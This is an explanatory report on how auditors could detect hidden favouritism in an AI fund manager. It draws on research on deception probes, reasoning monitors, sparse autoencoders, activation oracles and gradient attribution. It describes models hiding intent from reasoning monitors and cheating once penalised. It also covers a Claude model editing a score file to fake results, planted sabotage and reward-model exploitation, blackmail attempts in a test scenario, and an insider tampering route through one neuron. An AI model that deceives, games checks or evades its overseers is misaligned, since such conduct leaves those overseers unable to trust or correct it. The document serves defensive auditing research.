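The judge's lead is partly due to the study's design. To confirm that the test models were lying, the researchers kept only conversations in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The judge therefore always had the evidence, whereas a real manager might never write its objective down. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't produce separate reasoning, the judge scored 0.53 even on prompted lies. The selection bias is hard to avoid, because proving that a test model is lying requires some way of detecting the lie.

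Asking the model directly cannot replace these detectors. Cooney and colleagues asked an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B about four of the planted behaviours, with 40 questions on each. It falsely confessed in response to seven or eight of every 40 questions, compared with at most one for the two unmodified Qwen models. It also claimed to have a hidden objective and a goal that it was not meant to disclose. When asked similar questions, the replicated test model from the reward-model game denied having learned to exploit flaws in reward models, although it had, and falsely confessed to a secret objective to take over the world. If a fund manager confesses to favouring a firm, auditors should therefore put the same questions to the model it was built from, and ask the manager about firms that nobody suspects it of favouring.

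### What a probe may learn instead of deception

A probe learns whatever best separates its two training sets, which may not be deception. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model by asking it factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or deceptively. In 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples, the model had ignored the instruction and given the right answer. On the two sizes that Kumar checked, the probe separated these from honest answers just as well as it separated the real lies, so it may have been detecting the instruction to lie.

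A change in writing style can also make a probe fail. Kumar's probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on plain text. When the answers were written in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, an academic or a poet, the probe for the largest model fell to chance. Training on four of the styles raised the average AUROC on the other four to 0.983. A fund's auditors would need training examples in the styles its manager uses, such as trade memos, risk reports and letters to the board.

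Prompts that assign a role cause a more serious problem, because an AI fund manager will normally be given a role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer in its normal role. Most earlier probes could distinguish the characters' false answers from true answers the model gave as an ordinary assistant, but the two kinds of answer also came with different prompts. When the researchers placed both kinds after the same character prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 0.901 to 0.328, which is worse than chance.

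One cause was that many probes score obedience as honesty. The researchers asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared the probes' scores for a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. On a set of such questions, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4, meaning they tended to rate the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful. If an insider had added an instruction to a fund manager's prompt to praise the transformer maker, a misleading memo that did so would also be obedient, and such a probe might not flag it.

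The researchers built a better probe by adding examples in which the prompt required a false answer, so that answering truthfully meant disobeying the prompt. This probe scored 0.976 on the character test. They expect that other misleading patterns remain. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on the tests for three known patterns, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

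Different kinds of deception also call for different probes. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance. Across ten sets of deceptive answers, the standard wording gave an average AUROC of 0.689, the best single alternative gave 0.721, and choosing the best wording for each set gave 0.797. Instructions about concealment, for instance, worked well on a model that was hiding its abilities. The researchers chose the best wording after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper limit, but tests on artificial data suggest that auditors could come close to it if they knew what kind of deception to expect.

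A fund knows roughly what kind of deception it fears, which should help, but examples from the right setting seem to matter more than a well-chosen instruction. Natarajan and colleagues' probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets when trained on part of the same set. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar difference on Mistral Small. A standard probe averaged 0.47 on four unfamiliar kinds of lie, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on examples of each kind. A fund is unlikely to have a collection of confirmed lies by its own AI manager, so its auditors would have to produce the examples themselves.

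### Reading the written reasoning

The judge in Cooney and colleagues' study relied on the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that stated plans to cheat on coding tasks in their reasoning, and a second language model that caught them by reading those plans. When OpenAI penalised models for stating these plans, most of the cheating continued but the models hid their intent. A fund that retrained its AI manager whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning could get the same result.

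Probes have a similar weakness. Kumar cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which training a model against a probe reduced the probe's scores to chance while the model went on deceiving. Auditors should keep the results of either method out of the manager's training.

Reading the model's reasoning became less dependable with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. OpenAI also measured how well models could alter their reasoning on request. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra did so in 60.9 per cent of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra sometimes wrote much less when told that someone was monitoring it, and some of its successful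 simulated attacks contained no written reasoning.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no sign of hidden reasoning within ordinary-looking text, and says the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model's ability to control its reasoning also doesn't prove that it intends to deceive. Inc. Russia describes an OpenAI study in which models with more control over their reasoning were, in some tests, no better at evading monitors.

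Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra also can't yet hide its methods consistently on complicated problems. This offers a fund limited reassurance, because rating one company's accounts may be an easy task for such a model. The model could favour certain companies across thousands of simple ratings that need little written reasoning, while the long analyses that auditors can read remain sound.

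Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor is better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of the work before it writes anything. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting and extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

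A fund can avoid part of the problem through its choice of model. The study that Inc. Russia describes builds on earlier OpenAI research, which found that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing. The extra computing would probably be easier to provide for a fund that makes a few thousand decisions a day than for a company that serves millions of users. The auditors would also need the original reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 paper suggests that companies could show users a summary instead, but a summary might omit a crucial sentence.

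### Ten thousand flags for 95 lies

Even a probe as good as the original Apollo results would produce mostly false alarms if lies were rare. Let r be the share of decisions that involve a deceptive statement, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is then

rD / (rD + (1 − r)F)

Suppose a manager makes 1 million decisions and deceives the fund about 100 of them. A probe that detects 95 per cent of deceptions catches 95. If it also has a 1 per cent false-positive rate, it flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest decisions. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,094 flags is correct. At ten minutes per flag, one person would need about 42 working weeks to check them all, and the checks might not settle whether a memo was deceptive.

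For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence would take about 31,500 honest decisions without a false alarm. The 1 per cent rate in the Apollo results is for unrelated chat, and the rate on investment memos could be higher. At 5 per cent, there would be about 50,000 false alarms.

A probe that is nearly useless for judging one memo could still clearly identify a beneficiary if the auditors count flags by firm. Suppose the million decisions are spread equally across 1,000 firms, and all 100 deceptive ones concern the transformer maker. A typical firm would get about ten false flags, with a standard deviation of about three, while the transformer maker would get about 104 flags in total.

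This only works if false alarms are spread evenly, and the findings on style suggest they may not be. A firm with unusually worded filings, or one whose business involves secrecy, might attract flags for innocent reasons. Auditors could check by replacing the firm's name with a rival's in the flagged files, as in the matched-name test, and running the probe again. If there were just as many flags, the files would probably be the cause.

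### When the manager believes its own memo

A hidden objective doesn't have to produce any lies, which is the main reason a lie detector cannot serve as a detector of favouritism. In the earlier example, the honest forecast for the transformer maker was 1 per cent, but the manager bought as if it were 1.5. If the manager still estimates 1 per cent but writes 1.5 in its memo, the memo is a lie and a probe might detect it. But training could have raised the estimate itself. The manager would then write 1.5 per cent because that is its forecast, and a perfect lie detector would correctly classify the memo as honest.

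Auditors could try to tell these cases apart by asking the manager to forecast the firm's return when nothing depends on the answer. They might, for example, present the question as a historical exercise in which nobody will trade. Von Klinski and colleagues use a similar method to establish what a model believes, asking each question five times in a setting that gives the model no reason to lie. If the manager answered 1 per cent in the exercise and 1.5 per cent in its memos, it would be contradicting itself. If it answered 1.5 per cent in both, its forecast could be biased towards the firm or simply right. Auditors could then expose a bias only through comparison with other firms or other forecasters.

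A memo can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. For example, the manager could list three good reasons to buy the transformer maker's shares and leave out a lost contract. According to Zvi, OpenAI reports that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work, so this is a realistic concern. Probes trained on concealment might detect such omissions better than probes trained on false facts. But if the bias is in a separate forecasting model, the language model may have no information about the bias when it reports the figure.

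Cooney and colleagues accept that a model could have an unwanted goal without being aware enough of it to report it. They still see a reason to keep working on lie detectors, which is that the most dangerous hidden goals may require awareness, because the model would have to follow a consistent plan on many occasions without getting caught. In a fund, this argument applies better to entrenchment than to favouritism. A manager that buys illiquid assets before each performance review and gives a different excuse every time probably needs some representation of its plan, whereas steady favouritism requires only a forecast that is always slightly too high.

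### Training a probe for favouritism

Auditors could train a probe to detect favouritism whether or not the manager is lying. No published study appears to have done this, so the following design is inferred from work on deception.

It would be better for the auditors to collect examples by training copies of the manager to favour known firms, as in the auditing game for fund managers. The easiest method would be to prompt the manager to favour a firm and compare its activations with those from a neutral prompt, but the resulting probe might only detect the instruction, as Kumar's probes may have done. Cooney and colleagues' results also suggest that such a probe would work poorly on a loyalty that came from training.

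They should not simply compare a copy that favours the transformer maker with an unmodified one. The probe could then learn to recognise the extra training, or the firm's name. A crossed design avoids both problems:

| | Files on firm A | Files on firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained to favour firm A | Favour | No favour |
| Copy trained to favour firm B | No favour | Favour |

Each firm and each copy appears equally often under both labels, so the probe can't use either to predict the label. It could still use the decision, because a manager buys a favoured firm more often. To prevent this, the auditors would vary the strength of the evidence and select files so that purchases and rejections were equally common under both labels. They would vary the style of the memos for the same reason. They would also add cases in which the prompt openly tells the manager to hold more of a firm, and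 label them as no favour, so that the probe didn't mistake obedience to the mandate for hidden loyalty.

The auditors would need copies of the model that favour more than two firms. With 40 copies, each favouring a different firm, they could train the probe on 30 and test it on the other ten. If it failed on those ten, it would have learned only about particular firms. The auditors should also train the probe on copies that acquired their loyalty from documents and test it on copies that acquired it from demonstrations, since nobody will know how a real loyalty arose. They should set the probe's threshold using the fund's ordinary files instead of unrelated chat.

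A single probe may not work across all the copies. Cooney and colleagues trained their detectors separately for each test model, whereas this design needs a probe that works on a manager with no confirmed examples of favouritism. The copies would start from the same model as the suspected manager, so their activations should be similar, but a loyalty that developed by accident might look different from one that auditors planted. The copies would also inherit any loyalty the original had, so if the real beneficiary were among the training firms, some of its files would be mislabelled. The auditors should therefore leave their main suspects out of the training data.

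## Tracing which internal features drive an allocation

A probe for favouritism needs labelled examples, which auditors would have to create. Auditors can also use white-box tools that don't need such examples. They start from a decision the manager has already made, such as buying the transformer maker's shares, and look for the computations that produced it.

### An active feature during a purchase

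Suppose the auditors run 1,000 files under the transformer maker's name, and the manager buys on 550 of them. It buys on 500 when the files carry competitors' names. The auditors then find a feature in the language model for the transformer maker's name that is active while the manager decides to buy. This doesn't show that the feature drives the purchases, because it is also active in the 450 files on which the manager didn't buy, all of which contain the name.

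The feature is active in files with a buy rate of 55 per cent and inactive in the competitors' files, which have a buy rate of 50 per cent, so it is correlated with buying. But the firm's name may also activate features for its home town, chief executive and owner, which would be correlated with buying too. The comparison can't show whether one of these features is raising the score while the others have no effect. To find out, the auditors need to know how the decision would change if a feature changed. Some tools estimate this, while others only show what the activations contain.

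### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations h from one layer and computes a strength for each of its features, of which there are often tens of thousands:

f_i = max(0, u_i·h + b_i)

It then rebuilds the activations by adding up a fixed pattern d_i for each feature, in proportion to the feature's strength:

ĥ = c + Σ f_i d_i

Training adjusts u, b, c and d to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over a large body of text:

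L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σ f_i

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy of the activations. The second penalises active features, so the network learns to describe each piece of text with only a few of them. The constant β sets the balance between the two. (The patterns d_i have a fixed length, because otherwise the network could evade the penalty by shrinking the strengths and enlarging the patterns. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active.)

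The output is a list of numbered features and their strengths. People or another language model then have to label the features, and a label can be wrong or too broad.

The autoencoder is trained to copy activations accurately, and its loss L has no term for the model's decisions, so it learns features that help describe ordinary text. A small company that the text rarely mentions may have no feature of its own, since leaving it out barely increases L. A weak preference for a company could also lie in h − ĥ, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to copy, and so be missing from the list of features.

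The features an audit finds also depend on the input. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran their sparse autoencoder on 50 general questions, took the 50 strongest features at each token, and had a language model discard the tokens whose features had no common theme. General questions probably wouldn't activate features related to a loyalty to the transformer maker, so a fund's auditors should instead use files on that company and its competitors.

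### Putting activations into words

The logit lens relies on a step that every language model performs anyway. After the last layer, the model multiplies its activations by a fixed matrix U, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, for coming next. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the activations h at an earlier layer:

scores = U·norm(h)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The output is a ranked list of words. If "overvalued" ranked high while the manager read a file that never used the word, the auditors would have a clue about how the model was assessing the company.

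The weakness of this method is its assumption that all layers encode information in the same way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic published in July 2026, corrects for this with what it calls the Jacobian lens:

scores = U·norm(Jh)

The matrix J measures how much a small change in h would alter the last layer's activations at the current and later tokens, averaged over 1,000 varied prompts. A word therefore ranks high if the activations would tend to make the model say it at some point, even if not immediately. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are still mostly unreadable. The basic version also finds only single-token words, so it could miss a company whose name takes three tokens.

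An activation oracle answers questions about a model's activations, and its answers are in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues describe how to make one in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They start with a copy of the model under study and give it a question that contains placeholder tokens. At an early layer, they add the activations they want to interpret to those placeholders, scaled to the size of the existing activations. They then train the copy on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a text is positive or which words came just before it. Training an oracle for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on a single advanced chip.

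The oracles could find information that the researchers had trained into a model but that was not in its input. In one test, the models hinted at a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, the oracle read out facts about invented people that the models had learned in training. It was right about 14 per cent of the time for models with public weights and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5.

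An oracle that is usually wrong could still be useful if its output showed which answers were unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't do this, because they didn't train it to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence. When an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, the best method is to have the oracle score each one. This suits a fund, which has a list of firms it may invest in. But some firm will always score highest, so the auditors would need to check whether the same firm also scores highest for a version of the model with no suspected loyalty.

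Training the oracle on the suspected manager itself can make it less likely to report what the manager is hiding. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this with models that each hid one of five secret words. Among the models that gave the clearest hints, an oracle trained on the original, unmodified model named the word 94 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 71 per cent for an oracle trained on a model hiding a different word, and to 35 per cent for one trained on a model hiding the same word. The word was still detectable inside the oracle, which had learned not to report it. Auditors should therefore train their oracle on a version of the manager from before it acquired the suspected loyalty, if one exists.

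A correct answer from an oracle shows what the model's activations represent, but not why the manager bought anything. If the answer is that the activations concern the transformer maker's owner, the auditors still have to test whether that information influenced the purchase.

### Measuring what a decision depends on

Gradient attribution starts from the decision. Let z be the model's score for the answer "buy" minus its score for "sell". If the model can give only these two answers, the probability that it buys is σ(z), the same function that turns a probe's total into a score. The model converts each token t of the file into a list of numbers, e_t, before its first layer. The attribution score for that token is

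s_t = ‖∂z/∂e_t‖

which measures how strongly z would respond to a small change in those numbers. Adding up the scores of all the tokens in the company's name, its debt figures or its list of shareholders gives a score for each part of the file.

These scores have no sign, so they can show that the name affects the decision but not whether it helps or harms the firm. For an internal feature, auditors can calculate a signed version:

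A_i = f_i · ∂z/∂f_i

A estimates how much z would fall if the feature were absent. A buy rate of 55 per cent corresponds to z = 0.2, and 50 per cent to z = 0. If the feature for the owner has a strength of 4 and each unit adds 0.05 to z, then A is 0.2, enough to account for the whole gap in z between the transformer maker and its competitors.

The estimate assumes that the effect of a small change can be scaled up, which is often untrue in a network with many layers. Relevance patching is meant to make the estimate more reliable. It also works backwards from the decision, but at steps where the ordinary gradient is erratic, it uses rules that divide the step's output among its inputs.

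Gradients can also be zero when favouritism has had its full effect. Suppose the optimiser may hold at most 2 per cent of the fund in any one firm, and an inflated score has already pushed the transformer maker to that limit. A slightly higher or lower score would not change the position, so the gradient of the position would be zero. Auditors would have to calculate the gradient of the language model's score separately, or lift the limit in a simulation.

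### Comparing the manager with its earlier version

If the fund has kept the version of the model that it used before an update, auditors can look for what the update changed. The simplest method is to run both versions on the same files and subtract their average activations:

δ = mean(h_new) − mean(h_old)

Whatever the two versions have in common cancels out in δ, which the auditors can then interpret with the logit lens or an activation oracle. Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on models they had trained to give one of three kinds of bad advice, including risky financial advice. The oracle could usually identify the kind from δ, even though the models were responding to innocuous prompts. It did about as well as an earlier method that needed adjustment for each model.

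The difference is harder to interpret when the prompts are unrelated to the hidden information. Bersia and Gaintseva found that the secret word ranked high in δ while a model was giving hints about it, but when the conversation was about something else, the result was sometimes close to chance, especially for models trained to refuse questions about the word. If the manager favours the transformer maker only during takeover bids, auditors would probably need files about takeover bids to see the loyalty in δ.

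Comparing weights does not require choosing prompts. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that subtracts the old weights from the new ones and keeps only the dominant direction of change, which strengthens a planted behaviour relative to everything else. On AuditBench, this greatly improved detection in models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but barely helped with models trained on demonstrations.

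None of these comparisons can detect a loyalty that was already in the old version, and they work best when the update changed little else. Karvonen and colleagues' test models had each learned one narrow behaviour, but a supplier's update would normally change the model in thousands of legitimate ways.

### Ten decisions and a hidden rule

No study has compared these tools on an investment manager, but one has compared them on a similar task. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each model decided whether to buy a car, watch a film or treat a request as a breach of policy. It saw ten fields, such as a car's brand, colour, price and horsepower, and the rule used one to four of them. A rule might accept new cars below a certain price and used cars above a certain horsepower.

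The researchers also trained a third of the models to give the true reason after each answer, a third to give no reason, and the rest to confidently give a false reason based on fields that played no part in the rule. An AI fund manager would resemble this last group if it bought the transformer maker's shares because of who owns the company, then wrote a memo justifying the purchase by its order book.

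The auditor was a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 received ten randomly chosen decisions and the output of at most one tool, then wrote down its guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other cases, and the researchers counted how often its prediction matched the audited model's decision.

| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
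| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |

When the models gave true reasons, reading those reasons worked better than any tool. When they gave no reasons or false ones, the two gradient methods improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing, which maps how features in different layers affect one another, did not reliably improve accuracy. Each average has a margin of error of about two points, but comparisons between tools are more precise because the auditor saw the same decisions with every tool.

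Zhong and colleagues prove that a tool can raise even a perfect auditor's accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information the tool's output provides about a decision beyond what the auditor can learn from the observed decisions, the stated reasons and the new case itself. If a model truthfully states its whole rule, I is zero and even the best tool can't improve the auditor's accuracy. This is a reason to keep the manager's memos in the audit even though they may be false. If the rule in a memo correctly predicts the manager's later decisions, the auditors have less need to examine the manager's internals.

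The gradient methods identified which fields mattered much better than their accuracy suggests. The researchers measured this with F1, which rewards an auditor for naming the right fields and penalises it for naming wrong ones. For models that gave no reasons, relevance patching scored 78.4 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for the auditor without a tool. On rules with four fields, the scores were 56.7 and 34.0 per cent, although accuracy was poor with every tool because the auditor couldn't work out the thresholds. F1 is more relevant than accuracy for auditors looking for favouritism, because they mainly want to know whether the firm's name or owner affected the decision.

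The benefit of relevance patching also shrank as the auditor saw more decisions. With only three decisions instead of ten, it raised accuracy by about ten points. In a fund, auditors can run thousands of matched files on listed shares, so gradients may add little to black-box tests there. Gradients could be more valuable for decisions that are slow or expensive to repeat, such as the purchase of a power station.

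A simple black-box program nearly matched the white-box tools. It generated decision rules that fitted the ten observed decisions and took a majority vote among them. It scored 77.1 per cent on models that gave no reasons and 78.5 per cent on those that gave false ones, almost as high as relevance patching. The program had an advantage because its design relied on the rule being a decision tree. Auditors who can describe what form a favour would take may be able to write a similar program.

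### Why most tools didn't help

To find out why the tools differed, the researchers examined the importance scores each tool gave to five of the fields in 80 of the car-buying models. For relevance patching, differences between the fields explained only 3 per cent of the variation in scores, and whether a field was part of the hidden rule explained another 56 per cent. For the logit lens, the figures were 47 per cent and 2 per cent. The logit lens was therefore mostly showing that the model represented a field, such as the car's brand, whether or not it affected the decision.

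The researchers conclude that most tools show how a model represents the task, while gradients show what decides the answer. A model has to represent all ten fields to read the case, but its rule may use only one. Similarly, the manager will represent the transformer maker's name, owner, debts and order book whenever it reads the company's file, so a tool that lists strong representations will list all of them.

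Using gradients to choose among a sparse autoencoder's features did not solve the problem. With this method, whether a field was part of the rule explained only 0.1 per cent of the variation, perhaps because the autoencoder's features divide up the computation in a way that doesn't match the rule. Tools that failed in this study may still help elsewhere, since the test models were small and the rules were simple.

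The researchers had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours and $600 trying to improve the auditor. The best of the 78 versions it tried was only one to two points more accurate than relevance patching alone. That gain came from better use of the existing tools, and the agent found no new source of information inside the models.

### Suppressing a feature and running the cases again

Gradients only estimate what would happen if a feature changed. Auditors with white-box access can test the estimate by changing the feature. To suppress feature i, they subtract its contribution from the activations at every token:

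h′ = h − f_i d_i

The rest of the model then runs as usual on the altered activations. The auditors repeat this for the transformer maker and its competitors, using the same files under each name. In an invented example, they find the following buy rates:

| Name on the file | Feature active as usual | Feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer maker | 55% | 51% |
| Competitors | 50% | 50% |

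Suppressing the feature reduces the gap between the firms from five points to one, so the feature accounted for about four points of the tilt. The competitors' files are essential because they show that suppression didn't lower the buy rate for every firm by four points, which would have meant it only made the manager more cautious in general.

This test needs more data than the original comparison because the auditors must estimate four buy rates instead of two. If each cell of the table uses different files, they would need about 4,900 files per cell to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a four-point change in the gap. Using the same files in all four cells would reduce that number considerably.

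Removing any feature might disturb the model, so the auditors should also suppress unrelated features of similar strength and check that the gap stays the same. They could then add the suspected feature while the manager processes a competitor's file. If the manager buys the competitor more often, the feature can create the tilt as well as help sustain it.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work on the Jacobian lens, describes experiments of this kind on Claude. The researchers asked Claude how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has. The lens showed "spider" partway through the computation, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. The pattern for "spider" could have been a by-product, but when the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using the pattern to work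 out its answer.

If suppressing the feature for the transformer maker's name removes the tilt, the auditors learn little, because the matched-name test already showed that the name mattered. Suppressing it would also remove the manager's legitimate knowledge of the firm. The auditors would learn more by suppressing the feature for the firm's owner instead. If the tilt disappeared, and suppressing the features for competing firms' owners had no similar effect, they would have reason to think that the manager was responding to this particular owner. They would still have to rule out the owner's reputation as an innocent cause.

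If suppressing a feature doesn't change the allocation, the feature may still be involved. A sparse autoencoder can divide one concept among several features, and a model may carry the same information by more than one route. Auditors should suppress related features together before ruling out their involvement. They should also test the feature under the suspected trigger condition, since a feature that matters only during takeover bids will seem harmless in ordinary files.

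### One neuron that changes investment decisions

In an August 2026 study of language models as investors, Park and colleagues, whose measurements of π with and without company names appeared earlier, showed that a very small intervention can have a large effect. They looked for a single neuron that could control a model's overall tendency to buy or sell. They added a constant to the neuron's value at every token and left the prompt and the weights unchanged.

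The researchers began with a gradient. For each neuron they calculated

G = |(1/N) Σ_s Σ_p ∂z_s/∂a_p|

where a_p is the neuron's value at token p, z_s is the buy score minus the sell score for company s, and N is the number of companies. A large G means that raising the neuron's value slightly would push decisions in a consistent direction across companies. This gave them a shortlist. They then used some of the companies to work out how large a constant would produce each target value of π, and checked the result on the rest. They kept the neuron with the smallest error, which for Qwen3-8B was 0.038 on a scale from −1 to +1.

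In all five models, π moved steadily in one direction as the researchers increased the constant. The intervention could move four of them almost all the way from always selling to always buying. Llama 4 Scout, which had a strong tendency to buy, became nearly neutral, and about a third of its decisions changed. The models' scores on seven general and financial tests changed by at most 1.6 percentage points, so the intervention did not work by making them generally less capable.

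The neuron also affected how the models did research. Qwen3-8B had to search the transcript of a company's latest earnings call, choose which passages to read and write a short memo. When the researchers used the neuron to make the model less inclined to buy, it searched for bad news 88 per cent more often and gave bad news 74 per cent more weight in its memos. A sceptical system prompt also worked at first, but its effect faded as the researchers added more text, while the neuron's did not. Auditors could therefore read a memo that looks balanced and quotes its sources accurately, and still miss a bias in what the AI manager chose to read.

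The researchers also had Qwen3-8B decide four times a week whether to buy each of 427 stocks, from August 2025 to February 2026, and each week built a portfolio from the 100 stocks with the most "buy" decisions. Without the intervention, so many stocks tied for the highest possible score that chance determined which ones were included. Reducing the model's tendency to buy spread out the scores and changed the portfolio. At the strongest settings, the portfolio's return relative to risk was higher than that of 95 per cent of random portfolios, but the test covered only 28 weeks of returns and ignored trading costs. The researchers do not claim that the method is profitable.

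The neuron changes the model's stance on all companies, so none of this demonstrates favouritism. If it adds the same amount to every company's score, the ranking stays the same except where scores reach their maximum or minimum. These results also don't prove that the model normally uses that neuron to make investment decisions. At least four neurons in Qwen3-8B could move π across its full range, and adding a large constant may give a neuron values that it never has in ordinary use.

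Auditors could test for favouritism by repeating the portfolio experiment with the transformer maker and its competitors. In that experiment, the model saw headlines about the market and each company's sector, but none about the company itself. It therefore had the same evidence for every company in a sector, and a lasting difference between their scores would have to come from their names. If the manager bought nearly everything, auditors could first use a neuron like this one to bring its buy rate close to 50 per cent, where favouritism would be easiest to see.

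The study also suggests a way to tamper with a manager. An insider who controlled the software that runs the model could add a constant to one neuron whenever a file mentioned the transformer maker. The prompt and stored weights would still match what the supplier delivered, so auditors who inspected only those would find nothing wrong. They would also have to examine the running software, or compare the manager's decisions with those of a clean installation.

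### What developers report about their own models

Developers have begun to use these tools on models they release. The system card that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing graphs as practical ways to investigate behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used gradient attribution to find which features had an effect. The features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

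The audit of Opus 4.6 found behavior similar to a fund manager falsifying its results. Asked to improve a system's performance score, the model instead edited the file containing the score. The Jacobian lens showed the word "realistic" when the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" while it typed the false values. Anthropic interprets "realistic" as a probable sign that the model was trying to make the figures look plausible. The edit itself was the clearest sign of misconduct, and the lens evidence is less clear because "manipulation" can also describe ordinary work on data.

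The lens was more informative about models with planted objectives. In one model that had learned to write subtly sabotaged code, the lens showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of an unremarkable-looking answer to an ordinary request. It showed no such words in an unmodified model given the same request. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, it showed "reward" and "bias", which would have been valuable clues for the teams in Anthropic's auditing game.

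Anthropic also suppressed a model's apparent recognition that it was in a test. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and the model never attempted blackmail. After the researchers switched off the patterns for such words, it attempted blackmail in some runs. A fund's auditors could do the same with their matched files and the news of a successor. If a favour appeared only after they suppressed these patterns, the earlier clean result would have depended on the manager recognising the test. They would also need to suppress unrelated patterns to check that the disturbance itself didn't cause the favour.

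The overall verdicts in system cards address a different question from the one a fund would ask. The card for Claude Mythos 5, which also draws on interpretability, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. That is a risk for a fund but not a hidden objective. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. If a model favoured one firm by the amount calculated earlier, the effect would be far too small to change that rating.

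The Jacobian lens may also tend to miss favouritism. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, wrote fluent Spanish. Continuing text, the task Claude had practised most, did not depend on the pattern that the lens could read. When the researchers removed all such patterns, Claude could barely do multi-step reasoning, but it still judged whether a text was positive or negative about as well as before.

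Rating a company's news is closer to that kind of judgment than to a chain of reasoning. A manager that had learned to score the transformer maker slightly too high might do so without the lens showing any readable word for the firm's owner or for favouritism. Entrenchment that required planning over several reviews would be more likely to show up there. To detect a small, steady favour, auditors would do better to use gradients to find the parts of the file that affect the score, then change those parts and rerun the files.

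## The access each test needs, and whether a public auditor can get it

Auditors need access to a model's internals to compute gradients. A fund that rents its language model from a supplier can't give them that access, but it can provide other evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigations of AI failures by what the investigator can obtain. A company that deploys someone else's model normally has the logs, the prompts in use, the document stores that the model searches, a record of its actions, and the settings that connect the components. It doesn't have the weights or the training data. An outside regulator who arrives after an incident often starts with only inputs and outputs.

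A public auditor's access therefore depends on its right to see what the fund holds, and on what the fund has persuaded the supplier to provide.

### What each test consumes

In the table, "unrestricted querying" means auditors can run the whole manager on any files they choose, as often as they like, with its orders going to a simulator.

| Test | Access it requires | Computing and staff | Possible with logs and queries alone? |
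|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing trades with the benchmark or another manager | Decision logs | Little computing; a financial analyst | Yes |
| Balanced files and matched names | Unrestricted querying | Thousands to millions of runs; a statistician | Yes |
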